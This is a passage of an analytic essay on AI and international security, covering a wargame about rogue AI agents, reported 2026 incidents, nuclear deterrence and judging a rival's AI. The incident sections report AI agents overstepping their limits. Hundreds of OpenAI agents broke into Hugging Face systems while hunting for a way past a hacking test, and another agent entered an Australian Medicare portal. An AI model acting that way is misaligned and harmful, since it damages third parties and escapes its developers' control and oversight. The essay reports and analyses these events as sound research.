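The participants wanted ways to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. In the second turn every group tried to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but nobody was sure how to carry out such an attack.

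Fifty people took part across the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, whereas nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. Even if the four groups had been randomly sampled and had all behaved the same way, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would do the same would extend down to about 40%. They were not randomly sampled, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs.

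The exercise is still useful for finding problems that nobody had prepared for. One is the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help, which follows from the situation and would arise however many people took part. But Smith and colleagues do not say how often participants blamed China in the first turn, so the exercise cannot show how likely an American government would be to attack the wrong country. Nobody played China either, although a Chinese government under the same attack would have been asking whether the United States was behind it.

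### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a real attack raised a smaller version of the same puzzle. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named no suspect. The company had reported the attack to the police but did not know which AI model had carried it out. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model with none. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost control of a test.

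The company's own AI tools went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intruder's actions in hours rather than the usual days, but this did not reveal who the intruder was. The intruder's techniques did not reveal it either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new, but the moves were familiar ones that a human might have made.

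OpenAI identified the attacker almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask about the attack, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to cancel Hugging Face credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and said so publicly the next day.

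OpenAI then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while looking for a way past a hacking test.

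The reviewers confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's and gave a much fuller account of the agents' actions. But the review was limited, with three people spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's summary, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The reviewers stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they pointed out. This is good evidence for most readers, but a suspicious foreign government would notice that OpenAI had chosen the reviewers and the dates.

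Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Investigators of an unexplained intrusion now have to take seriously the possibility that it was an accident, which should make them slower to blame a state. But a spy agency that gets caught could also claim that an experimental AI agent had escaped, and the claim would be hard to dismiss because this has really happened.

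### Eighty-three days in Australia

An earlier incident took far longer to come to light. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (the prime minister gave the date as 18 June), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and obtained some non-public files. OpenAI later said that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

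OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and needed several more days to confirm the weakness it described. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

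No law required OpenAI to report the breach, so it could have said nothing. In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports mandatory and plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

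### How a rival might have read these acts

Australia, an American ally, readily treated the breach as a company's mistake. China might have reacted differently if the portal had belonged to its health ministry and its investigators had found the intrusion first. They would have seen a capable intruder connected with an American company taking unpublished government data, and they would have heard nothing from the company for up to 83 days. At Hugging Face, they would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers working for six days, which looks much more like an organised campaign than anything the Pentagon saw in 1998.

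The little evidence of how China interprets such events is reassuring but weak. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the Medicare breach as the work of an OpenAI agent and did not accuse the American government of involvement. But the article appeared after OpenAI had taken responsibility, and the victim was another country, so it is a poor guide to how Chinese officials would judge an unexplained intrusion into their own systems.

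A confession would help them establish who carried out an attack more than whether anyone intended it. OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible is good evidence that they were, because it damaged the company's reputation and a company has little reason to make such an admission falsely. The claim that nobody intended the attack is less convincing, because a company covering for an intelligence agency would say the same. Beijing would be especially likely to doubt that claim if it regarded leading American AI companies as arms of the state. Even if it believed OpenAI about the agents, it might suspect that someone in Washington had wanted the data.

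The threat of retaliation cannot deter a government from an attack that nobody ordered and that the government does not know is happening. At most, the threat gives governments a reason to make their companies more careful. Washington and Beijing might use the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 to send a warning or an apology, but only once the company knows what its agents have done. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have needed as long as 54 days to find out.

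## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

Governments find it hard to tolerate doubt about whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack, because their power to deter depends on those forces. The forces survive mostly by hiding. Submarines stay at sea for months, and trucks move missiles between tunnels and forests. Leaders also keep several separate ways of sending a launch order. An attacker would have to defeat all of these at almost the same moment, and no public evidence shows that any state can do this, with or without AI. But a government that fears losing its deterrent may change how it handles its weapons long before anyone is able to disarm it.

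Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss whether AI could make such a strike possible. In their account, an attacker could take away a rival's ability to retaliate by destroying every weapon, cutting the rival's leaders off from their forces, or building missile defences that would stop whatever survived. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Fearon agrees in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s a country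 with a large lead in AI could build what it needs for such a strike.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little on their own. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors pick up the disturbance from a steel hull, and radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's surface wake. Pimpale proposes adding satellites that measure depth with lasers, which could find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. But Pimpale accepts that satellites could detect a submarine only for a while, and that underwater drones would then have to follow it.

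Winter-Levy doubts that drones could expose missile submarines. Most drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so an attacker would need an enormous number. Some would have to operate in waters where the rival's navy could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could move their submarines to large lakes such as Superior and Baikal if they could no longer hide them in the oceans.

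A twenty-year forecast depends on how fast science moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. Better sensors might use superconductors, which are extremely sensitive to magnetic disturbances but need very low temperatures. AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to show the problem. Faster science would also help navies hide their submarines, but this benefit would come more slowly, because a navy can install new software much sooner than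 it can replace a fleet.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. Finding these trucks suits AI better, because the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Photographs from Beijing's military parades could help train the software.

Most unclassified studies assume that an attacker would use nuclear explosions to cover the whole area where a launcher might be. That area grows with the time since the last sighting. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, but within only about 80 after five minutes. (The real areas are smaller, since heavy trucks mostly need roads.) Faster analysis could therefore let an attacker use far fewer warheads.

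The same geometry helps the defender, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Crews can also drive under netting and send out decoy trucks. Moving at night or under cloud has helped in the past, but radar satellites work in both conditions. Missile flight time also helps the defender. A land-based missile takes nearly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so even a perfect sighting is old when the warhead arrives. An attacker could shorten this by firing from a submarine closer in, and Pimpale estimates that a missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Most of the countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a state that is behind in AI can still use them.

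### Command networks

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Other nuclear states also have many backups. AI would make little difference to the deepest command bunkers, some of them 700 metres underground, because they are hard to destroy even once found.

Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter. Such an attack might delay an order to retaliate while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks that an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system, but that software flaws discovered by AI could help confuse the people who rely on it. To use such flaws, the attacker would have to stay undetected inside the network for a long time. It could not test its malware on the real target without seeming to start a war, and it would know too little about a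 secret network to build a good copy to test on. Fearon adds that the defender can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and use printed code tables.

Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

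### Missile defence

A missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of warheads moving at twenty times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could help to distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data on the rival's decoys, and the rival hides this data and could falsify it during tests. A state could also bypass missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons by torpedo or smuggling them in.

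Attacking with missiles has usually cost less than defending against them. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no such help, defence would become the better investment. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, before counting any decoys.

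Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. At two American rocket companies, research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free but production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, because much of a part's price covers engineering and testing. That may be right, but almost every cost would have to fall for the total to drop tenfold.

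### Why the attacker needs near-certainty

Suppose a rival has eight submarines at sea and sixty mobile launchers, and AI gives an attacker a 95% chance of destroying each one. If each outcome is independent, the attacker has about a 3% chance of destroying them all. That rises to about 50% if the chance for each target is 99%, and to more than 90% if it is 99.9%. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

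The chances are probably not independent, since one clever decoy might fool the software everywhere. Complete success would then be more likely than 3%, but a failure could leave dozens of weapons intact. The attacker could not know in advance which would happen. As Fearon argues, the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI would have no good data for estimating the odds. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it, and then risk the country's cities on it.

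Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining the sensor data well enough may be impossible for any computer, and that AI may help the side hiding its forces more than the side looking for them. He calls this a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist on the limits of computing.

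This reasoning assumes that a leader would accept nothing short of complete success. But American policy has long included "damage limitation", which means trying to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach the United States, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the example, 95% accuracy would leave three or four of the 68 targets intact on average. A government that would never attack on those terms in peacetime might do so if it already believed nuclear war was coming.

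### What a frightened government might do

The uncertainty that restrains an attacker can alarm the state it might attack, which does not know how good its rival's software is and for which a wrong guess could be disastrous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a fear with no technical basis could still lead to a preventive strike.

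A frightened state can protect its deterrent in several ways, and most of them make an accident or a mistake more likely. It can adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This saves the missiles but leaves leaders only minutes to discover a false alarm. It can let lower-ranking officers launch if they lose contact with the capital, which gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. Or it can build more warheads, which its rival may take as preparation for an attack. Winter-Levy adds that even driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely.

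Fear also changes how leaders interpret a warning. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If leaders think the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, an alarm means about a 9% chance that the attack is real. If they come to think the nightly chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm means about a 91% chance, even though the sensors have not changed and the rival may have done nothing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false. He might have judged differently if he had believed that the United States had just learned to find Soviet submarines.

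One government's mistaken fear can make both sides more likely to strike. In the game of mutual fear described earlier, each state had an 11% chance of striking when the loss from being attacked while it waited was 0.6. Suppose one government wrongly believes that AI has raised its own loss to 1.1, and its rival knows this. The frightened government's chance of striking rises to 24%. The rival's forces are as safe as before, but its chance of striking rises to 18% because it has more reason to expect an attack.

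*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as one of three dangers, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. Rendall and his co-authors accept that Fearon may be right about countermeasures. But they argue, drawing on James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), that even unjustified worries about a first strike "might make states quick on the trigger in a crisis". They also worry that a weaker state might let AI make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with Dead Hand. Several governments have given assurances that they won't do this, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances under pressure.

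No state is known to have changed its nuclear posture because of AI, so the argument rests partly on how states have reacted to other unproven technology, of which missile defence is the closest case. American defences could not stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon notes that worry about them seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath them. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, deeply destabilising, years before it could work. Both governments had propaganda reasons to say this, but Russia also spent a good deal of money on Poseidon.

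Staff and a guest scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory already recommend preparing new weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that submarines and warheads take too long to modify if AI speeds up science. They think it is safer to prepare many different means of attack, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Their paper is not government policy, and it does not independently support the OpenAI paper, because Pruet helped to write both.

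Fearon thinks few leaders would plan a first strike in peacetime because they believed their odds had improved. He is more concerned about reciprocal fears in an intense crisis. He also thinks doubt could make war less likely, because if each side suspects the other has secretly broken into its military networks, neither can trust its own forces to carry out a complicated attack. That distrust would restrain a state considering war, but it would do little to calm one that thought it was about to lose its missiles.

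Winter-Levy points out that much also depends on whether a threatened state can adapt as fast as AI advances. A state that adapts too slowly sees its time to act running out, whether or not its rival intends to use the advantage.

### Capabilities that cannot be shown

A government could calm its rival by proving that it cannot find the rival's weapons, but this is very hard. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied military capabilities that work only while they stay secret. In a long peacetime rivalry, a state may gain political influence by revealing such a capability, but its rival can then develop countermeasures. Keeping it secret preserves its value in war but leaves rivals "unaware of, and unimpressed by" the real balance of power. Long (2016), in an earlier version of the argument, compared a hidden capability to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which deters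 nobody because its owners have not announced it.

Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. Software for finding mobile launchers does not meet the second condition, because a rival that knew how it worked could respond with netting, decoys and different driving habits. A state that had the software would therefore probably keep quiet, and a rival could not tell it from a state that had none.

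A rival that has never thought of the capability won't worry about it. But every nuclear state now knows that AI might help to find its weapons, so it has to guess what an adversary's silence about the capability means. A denial would help as little as Iraq's denial in 2002 that it had weapons of mass destruction. The United States could back up a denial only by opening its most secret intelligence systems to China or Russia.

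The physical projects are easier to judge. A rival can detect thousands of underwater sensors or a large constellation of interceptors while they are being deployed, and has years to respond. But better computer analysis of images a state already collects may leave no outward sign, so the rival has less evidence of such an advance and could have less warning before it arrives.

The Cold War offers some reassurance. Green and Long's work suggests that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most accounts acknowledge. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Moscow was slow to adapt. The United States never struck, but according to Winter-Levy it was also never close to finding every Soviet weapon.

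### When nuclear and conventional systems overlap

An attack that isn't aimed at a state's nuclear weapons may also make it fear a disarming strike, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this entanglement and argued in 2018 that it could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one by mistake.

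American early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also help defend against conventional missiles in a regional war. If China attacked them during a war over Taiwan, its only aim might be to get its conventional missiles through. But Washington would lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack and could conclude that one was coming. The 2018 American nuclear policy review said the United States might consider a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. This threat may discourage such attacks, but it also makes misreading one more dangerous.

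AI could make this kind of mistake more likely by giving states new reasons to attack shared systems. If China feared that AI was using satellite images to track its mobile launchers, it might blind the satellites to protect its deterrent. American officers who saw their satellites fail during a crisis could reasonably interpret the failure as the first step of an attack. Each government would be trying to protect its ability to retaliate but would appear to the other to be preparing a first strike.

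Cyberattacks raise the same problem but leave less visible evidence. An intruder looking for conventional war plans may enter a network that also carries nuclear orders. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off escalation. After the accidents of 2026, officers who found an AI agent in such a network would also have to consider that nobody may have sent it. A government relying on launch on warning would have minutes to work this out, while OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

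## Judging how advanced a rival's AI is

To decide whether a rival's AI threatens its missiles, a government must first judge how capable that AI is. It can count many of the inputs used to build a model, but it usually cannot see the model itself until the rival releases it. How the rival's military uses the model may stay secret for much longer.

### What outsiders can count

Developers train the most capable models on accelerators, chips designed to do large amounts of arithmetic. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that American data centres were reaching a gigawatt and using hundreds of thousands of accelerators. If one accelerator and its share of the cooling draw about 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt can run 500,000. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that such a site needs. Companies also announce much of their spending. By early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon,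 Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

A state can learn about a rival's AI research from papers and job advertisements, and sometimes from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the research had become secret military work, and wrote to Stalin. If an AI company stopped publishing, that would be weaker evidence, because companies also hide their methods from commercial competitors.

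A nuclear programme is easier to measure than an AI programme because it depends on a scarce material. Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, and no new idea could have made ten bombs' worth of it enough for a hundred. Better algorithms, however, can get much more out of the same chips. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, points out that new methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, which undermines forecasts based on hardware.

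Suppose an analyst estimates that a rival has 100,000 AI accelerators, give or take 20%, and that its algorithms could be between half and twice as efficient as American ones. The rival could then match an American developer that has between 40,000 and 240,000 of the same chips. An exact count of the rival's chips would narrow that range only to between 50,000 and 200,000.

A nuclear test is hard to hide because it leaves debris in the air or registers on seismometers around the world. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable, and a data centre draws much the same power whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A trained model is a file, so a state could steal one instead of building its own, though it would still need chips to run it. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* includes stolen capabilities among the things a government cannot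 be sure about. It adds that secrecy inside a government keeps many of its own analysts from knowing what their side has found out.

Analysts who judge a rival's AI by its largest data centres can also miss advantages it gains in its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful limits on training chips may not stop China from gaining such an advantage. Open models, which anyone can download, reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI well, and the factories then generate data that no foreign company has.

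A few years ago, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States and its allies still lacked the means to track Chinese AI closely enough to make sound decisions about it. Foreign governments can now download and test many of China's leading models. These tests show only the minimum China can do, because a developer may keep a better model to itself.

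### When the measurements disagree

Even a direct test's result can depend on how the tester runs it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare companies. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

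A foreign analyst with only the standard harness would have measured a score more than a third short of perfect, while the model's owner could get a nearly perfect score from the same model. The lower score is fairer for ranking companies, but the higher one is closer to what a rival would face, because a developer would use its best set-up. An analyst who tested the home country's model in its best set-up and the rival's in the standard one could also find a 37-point lead for the home country when the two models were equally good. Older results are little help, since the best model scored only about half of one percent when the foundation released the benchmark in March.

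METR rates AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. An analyst could infer that the strongest models had reached about that level, but not how far beyond it they had gone. If the figure doubled every four months, a country one year ahead would have models at 128 hours when its rival's were at 16, yet the tests might barely distinguish them.

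The third example provides firmer evidence. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone in Beijing can check these proofs, whereas they would have to trust a company's report of its own benchmark score. The proofs show that, at least in mathematics, OpenAI's public models were a poor guide to what its unreleased model could do.

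The manuscripts leave much unknown, including how much computing power the model used and whether its skill would carry over to breaking into networks or finding submarines. The number of failed attempts also matters, because 722 results from 1,000 problems would suggest a much more reliable system than 722 from 100,000. OpenAI also warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

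Green and Long describe the risk that showing strength will help rivals to counter it. OpenAI could show its strength without this risk because a checked proof reveals little about the model that produced it.

### The surprise of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American reasoning model then on sale. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many of them. DeepSeek had said that the final training of V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost roughly $5.6 million. It used 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about two months. A site with 200,000 chips could hold almost a hundred such runs at once. Satellite images would have shown little sign of a training run this small.

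The first reaction understated the model's cost. DeepSeek had explained in its paper that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, soon estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 accelerators of the same generation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* reports DeepSeek's claim that it did not use illegally imported chips, but also evidence that Chinese companies could be getting banned chips through Singapore. If so, American officials who relied on export records would have underestimated even the supply of chips, the visible input.

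Inattention also contributed to the surprise. According to the Jamestown Foundation, outside assessments had identified DeepSeek and its parent company as sophisticated innovators well before R1. A World Economic Forum commentary (2025) traces the groundwork to a 2017 national plan and the provincial plans, state-backed funds and light regulation that followed. An interviewee in The Washington Times (2025) argued that export controls had pushed Chinese engineers to look for solutions that American laboratories, with fewer constraints, had less need to find.

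Chinese developers can also progress quickly by training a model on the answers of a better one. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes campaigns to extract the abilities of American models through unauthorised access. A developer that depends on copying can stay close behind the leader, but its good test scores are weak evidence that it could overtake the leader alone. To judge how soon China might be ahead, officials would need to know how much of each gain came from copying, which may not be clear from the finished model.

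### What China wants from AGI

A rival that could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, may have other priorities. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers four ways of interpreting what is happening in China and whether it amounts to a pursuit of AGI. He concludes that the best description is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never.

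Other analysts disagree enough about China's aims to make a mixture plausible. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing has written AGI into its plans for modernising the country. It cites 2025 government measures that tie the most advanced models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Brookings thinks Chinese companies are playing "a different game" from the American race to AGI, although they too are rushing to build world-class models. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

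The same activity can support more than one of these readings. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *China's Embodied AI* that China is combining AI with robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a route to AGI. Some Chinese researchers doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and think a system has to learn by acting in the physical world. A robot factory could therefore be part of an AGI programme, or it could be purely commercial. An American analyst who took giant data centres as the sign of serious intent might miss such a programme.

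China also has many decision-makers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, while a ministry that supports the company may care mainly about productivity. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper carried an article on AGI and warfare by two scholars at a military college. But *PLA Daily translation*, a LessWrong post, notes that the article belonged to a column on AI in warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The article is therefore evidence of interest, but only weak evidence of a decision.

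Beijing's aims may explain why American ambitions have not alarmed it more. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) describes an event at which Harry Krejsa, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked why the claims of American laboratories had not already destabilised relations. Krejsa said that in Xi Jinping's place he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart connects this puzzle to the difference between the two countries' policies, with China concentrating on adopting AI. Chinese leaders may also have doubted the claims, or expected to catch up. Their calm could last for years if they care little about AGI, but a convincing demonstration could end it if they just don't believe the laboratories.

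### Companies taken for arms of the state

Private companies build the leading American models, and foreign governments may see little difference between those companies and Washington. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, studied the reaction to the match in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications.

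Xiao used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining other series that had followed a similar path before it. The military's publications on AI rose significantly above that estimate after AlphaGo. Xiao also read the texts and found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's ability as a sign of American power, though DeepMind was an American-owned company based in London and had built a program to play a game.

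The result is good evidence that a private firm's success can affect how a foreign military thinks. It does not show that anyone in Beijing expected an attack, and a military can publish more papers without changing its plans. AlphaGo's matches were also public and widely watched, so the study cannot show how officials would react to rumours of a secret model.

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Chinese readers after that had more reason to connect the companies with the American government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) expect that the government may buy strategic capabilities from such firms or become more closely involved with them. They add that adversaries might believe in close links even if few existed. The companies' own publications could encourage this belief. For example, Anthropic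 has called the prospect of Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a successful transition to powerful AI, a statement that a Chinese official could easily mistake for government policy.

Americans make the same judgement about China. In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler writes that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the military and private companies. There is evidence for part of this. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build tools using DeepSeek's models for the Chinese military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) also found firms with no declared state ownership among the winners of military AI contracts.

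A contract shows that an army uses a company's product, but not that the state directs the company's research. DeepSeek's models are open, so another firm could build a military tool from them without DeepSeek's help. To judge a company's connection to the state, an analyst would want to know how easily the government can give it orders and how readily its products serve military purposes. China's government may well be able to give companies orders more easily than the US government can, but the same general-purpose model can help a soldier in either country.

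Think tanks face the same suspicion. Stokes's study also covers when the United States might intervene against a Chinese project. When he published it, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times said it was worrying "how close this report sits to official Washington". Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* cited his White House career and his colleagues' government links. Those links are real, but the study was not a government plan.

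An observer who treats companies and the state as one actor can misjudge both readiness and intent. A chief executive who predicts superintelligence within a few years may be trying to attract investors, but a foreign intelligence service may take the prediction as evidence of American progress. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength on purpose, but an American company could cause similar fear in Beijing without anyone in Washington wanting it. The government might also be unable to correct the mistake, because if a company has not told officials what its newest model can do, they could sincerely deny a capability that exists.

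### Whether anyone would notice AGI

Many arguments about AGI assume that at some moment one country will have it and others will not. At a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed how to recognise AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports three definitions that speakers offered. One speaker thought of AGI as mental labour that developers could expand as far as their chips allowed, like having millions of programmers. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments in a lasting fog of war, and a third meant a system that could substantially speed up AI research. A country could meet one of these definitions years before it met another, so two intelligence agencies with the same evidence could disagree about whether China had AGI.

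The participants expected the relevant abilities to arrive unevenly and in pieces. They thought existing benchmarks were poor at detecting these abilities and wanted governments to watch for specific ones, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. The ARC-AGI-3 result gives some support to their doubt about benchmarks. OpenAI's model scored almost perfectly in one set-up, but the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that it was AGI.

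Some forecasters expect a sudden change, in which an AI system improves itself faster than people could. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will get a breakthrough it can defend, since China has been following American advances closely. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is less sure, because AI already helps with AI research, which makes unexpected leaps more likely. A sudden leap might also happen entirely inside one company's computers. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its uses were visible and built into military capabilities. On that view, foreign governments would first notice the weapons, perhaps long after the model behind them was built.

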